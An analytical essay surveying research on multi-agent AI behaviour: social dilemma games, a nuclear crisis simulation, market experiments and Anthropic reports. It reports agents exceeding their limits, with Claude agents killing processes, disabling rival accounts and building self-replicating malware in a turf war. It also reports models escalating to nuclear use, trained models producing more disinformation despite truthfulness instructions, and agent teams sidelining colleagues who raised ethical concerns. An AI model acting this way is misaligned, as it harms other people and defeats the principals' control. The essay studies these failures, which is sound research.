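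This result doesn't quite refute the earlier result about reasoning, because the experiments used different instructions as well as different models. A model that contributes generously when given no goal might still defect when told to maximise its points.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The last column shows how much of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation the agents closed on average.

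| Arrangement | How it works | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | The agents choose once | 7% |
| **Reputation** | Partners change every round, and agents see a record of past play | 23% to 32% |
| **Repetition** | The same partners play again, usually for several rounds | 59% |
| **Mediation** | A third party plays for any agent that hands over its move | 70% |
| **Contracts** | Agents agree to payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

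In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the other agent 2. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so each agent does best by cooperating whatever the other does. The agents had to write such contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

Contracts are close to the binding conditional offers that a good test would include as a control. The improvement from 7 to 80 percent therefore suggests that most of the loss came from the agents' inability to make binding agreements. As with the two research firms, an owner could approve of her agent's defection and still reject the joint result.

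The agents did not gain equally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned more on average than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average earnings were only 56 percent of the way from what it would have earned under universal defection to what it would have earned under universal cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes overly nice. A principal whose agent gave away that much might complain even though the group as a whole did well.

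The study also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever model earned the most. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 percent with contracts, mediation or repetition, but with none of these, the agents closed only 2 percent of the gap. So competition between models can help or hurt, depending on the rules. The study ran each combination of models only three times, and it used small games with known payoffs, which makes agreements much easier to write than in a real dispute.

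#### Failures that better play would fix

A stag hunt provides clearer evidence of an unendorsed result than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly struggled to find the better equilibrium. The agents' owners would have had reason to complain about both the result and how the agents played.

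Communication can greatly increase cooperation between agents. In a four-player stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a mixed group of models never cooperated without communication. When each agent could send one word, cooperation rose to 96.7 percent. In some stag hunts an agent has a reason to lie about its plans, but any such incentive evidently did little harm here. The result may not carry over to the patent dispute, where each agent would use its word to say "sixty".

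Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, added delays to a repeated dilemma. As delays grew, agents began to exploit slow responses, though nobody had told them to, but very long delays reduced the cycles of exploitation. This could be a problem for agents that wait for answers from their principals. A faster rival might exploit the wait, giving the safeguard of consultation a drawback that tests of a single agent would miss.

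### Games that one side has to win

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games simulating a crisis. Each turn, the two models in a game predicted each other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

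The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a share of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of moves. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

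The game may be part of the explanation. Every match had a winner, and several scenarios made backing down look disastrous, for instance because allies would defect. A concession that saved both countries from nuclear war would probably still have moved a model closer to defeat. If the leaders cared only about winning, no other outcome would have been better for both, but if they cared about keeping their cities, almost any settlement would have been better than nuclear war. Neither leader represented a real government, so there was nobody to ask which goal they had.

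GPT-5.2 never deliberately started an all-out war. Both of its all-out wars happened because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised actions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who gave that order might reject the war that followed. But accidents happened at some point in 86 percent of matches, so the order risked escalation, and whether she endorsed the war depends partly on whether she knew how large that risk was.

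The models' threats also usually failed. After a player took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In the earlier boycott example, firm A's owner approved of a threat because she expected the other side to give in nine times out of ten. If rivals respond more like Payne's models, an owner who allows threats on that basis greatly overestimates how often they work.

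GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. Its most extreme action in a typical game went from a nuclear alert or similar posturing without a deadline to threatening a strategic strike with one, and its share of wins rose from 0 to 75 percent. Payne warns that a model that looks safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. He also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the story, since each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. There were only 21 games, so the percentages could easily change in a second tournament.

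The experiment is good evidence about how these models play embattled leaders, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would lead a reluctant government into a war. Researchers could test that by keeping the same crisis but telling each model that its leader would accept an even division of the disputed territory and regards any nuclear war as a defeat.

### Agents with clashing orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, three agents with conflicting instructions worked on the same code and ended up in what the press called a turf war. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) describes agents that killed processes, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware.

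According to a Korean news report, *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026), agents running on Mythos 5 reconciled in 98 percent of cases, while Sonnet and Opus agents settled the conflict by force.

This comes closer to unendorsed conflict than anything in the nuclear game. Conflicting instructions explain why the agents had a dispute, but not why they used malware to settle it. One model nearly always found a peaceful solution, so at least one must have existed. A principal who asked for changes to some code would presumably be horrified to learn that her agent had attacked a colleague's agent.

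Reconciliation isn't always a success for the principals, though, since an agent can make peace by dropping its principal's request. Showing that the Mythos 5 agents did better for the people they served would require comparing their settlements with what those people wanted. It would also help to know how much force the instructions allowed, since the attacks were disobedience if force was forbidden but may have been obedience if each agent was told to protect its work at any cost.

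### Agents that depart from their instructions

Training a model to compete can also lead it to break its instructions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

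A larger model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the method that used the audience's thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales** | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| **Populist rhetoric in elections** | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
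| **Disinformation in elections** | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| **Disinformation on social media** | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| **Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media** | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter.

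The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff between popularity and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The full results still support the general claim that training for popularity can make models less honest, but they don't show that deception rises by a fixed amount with each extra sale.

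Two rival sellers who both train their models this way could end up in a social dilemma. With the method in the table, the trained Llama model won about 56 percent of sales against its untrained self. If both sellers use equally well-trained models, each goes back to winning half, but with more misleading pitches. Both might prefer a rule against such training, at least if they value their reputations. El and Zou didn't test such a rule or ask real sellers about one. When they asked people to compare product descriptions, people chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. That supports the claim that the training improves sales, but doesn't show whether a seller would endorse the lies.

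The way agents work together can also lead them to behave badly. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave business and programming tasks to single agents and to teams. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Some team members ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations.

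Each team served one client, so this wasn't a conflict between principals. The client had asked for more profit, so the team didn't clearly disobey either. The study is relevant because a developer who tested the agents one at a time would have missed the problem. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks that agents handled by email.

### Agents with someone to answer to

Experiments with markets give more detail about what the principals wanted. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) invented customers who each wanted particular dishes and amenities from a restaurant. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants. A customer valued a suitable meal at twice its average price and an unsuitable one at nothing. If a suitable meal cost $10 on average, the customer would gain $11 by buying it for $9 and lose $9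 by paying that for an unsuitable one.

When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. All the models did worse with a more realistic search tool. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total gains, by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

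These agents were trying to follow their instructions but chose badly. This failure of capability wastes money without any conflict. A better match would also have left the restaurant that made the original sale worse off, unless someone compensated it. So the known best outcome for customers isn't necessarily one that every principal would have preferred.

In Project Deal, the principals were real people, Anthropic's employees, who judged the trades afterwards. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The choice of model could greatly change a price. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

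The buyer gains what the seller loses from a lower price, though, so the cheaper sale caused no overall loss. The worst an agent could do to another was walk away, since nobody could sue, threaten or retaliate. The participants were also colleagues who would see each other at work.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents understood their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books. The agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as its principal's 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

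Anthropic thinks 61 percent is surprisingly good for such a short conversation. That may be true for books, but 61 percent would be a poor basis for deciding whether to sue. An agent in a dispute has to know whether its principal prefers a particular settlement to a particular fight, which is a stranger question than whether she likes crime novels, and the usual way to find out is to ask her.

But involving people can reduce the benefit of using an AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could ask an AI for advice, have it coach them, or let it act for them. More participants preferred the adviser (44 percent) than the delegate (19 percent), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when participants could delegate. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did,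 but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them.

So consultation could prevent some bad decisions and also undo some good ones. Whether overriding the AI left people worse off depends on why they did it. If they misjudged the game, they lost gains they would have wanted. If they wanted to treat someone in the group more fairly, or enjoyed bargaining, the measured surplus leaves out something they cared about. Their preference for the adviser is evidence that they wanted control, but it doesn't show whether they approved of the outcomes. They also had nothing comparable to a lawsuit to approve or reject in the games.

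### How much of the conflict was unendorsed

The main studies differ most in whom the agents acted for.

| Study | Principals | Was something better for all of them available? | Did anyone ask them for a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues** | None, and no stated goal | Yes for the agents, in tokens | No |
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | None beyond an order to maximise points | Yes, but often only with a way to enforce it | No |
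| **Payne** | Invented states | Only if the leaders cared about more than winning | No |
| **El and Zou** | Invented sellers, candidates and posters | Possibly, if rivals also held back | No |
| **Bansal and colleagues** | Invented customers and businesses | Yes for many customers, but not always for the businesses | No |
| **Anthropic, Project Deal** | 69 employees | Unclear, and the agents had no way to fight | Yes, about trades |
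| ***Choose Your Agent*** | 243 participants | Yes, if they shared the larger gains | Not about a conflict |

The games show that agents who follow their instructions can reach results that are worse for all of them, judged by those instructions. This supports the claim that loyalty to each principal doesn't guarantee a good joint outcome. Some of the loss disappears when agents can bind themselves with contracts, as the theory predicts.

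We can't tell from the experiments what share of conflicts between real agents would be unendorsed. Researchers chose the games because cooperation is difficult in them, so a defection rate of nearly 100 percent in a one-shot dilemma doesn't show how often such dilemmas arise. In none of these studies did researchers show the real principals of agents that fought what they could have had instead and find out whether they would have preferred it. The turf war between Claude agents may be the easiest case to start with, since one model has apparently shown that a settlement was possible.

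Any rate that researchers have measured could soon be out of date. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and later models have differed in both directions. The newer models in *CoopEval* cooperated less than GPT-4o. But Opus 4.5 closed much of the ethical gap that Shen and colleagues found with Opus 4.1, and Mythos 5 made peace where other Claude models attacked.

More capable models may well stop making mistakes such as accepting the first offer or missing the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. But defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the best way to follow an instruction to maximise one's own points, so a model that gets better at following that instruction will defect more reliably. Only a different instruction, or a way to make agreements binding, would change that.
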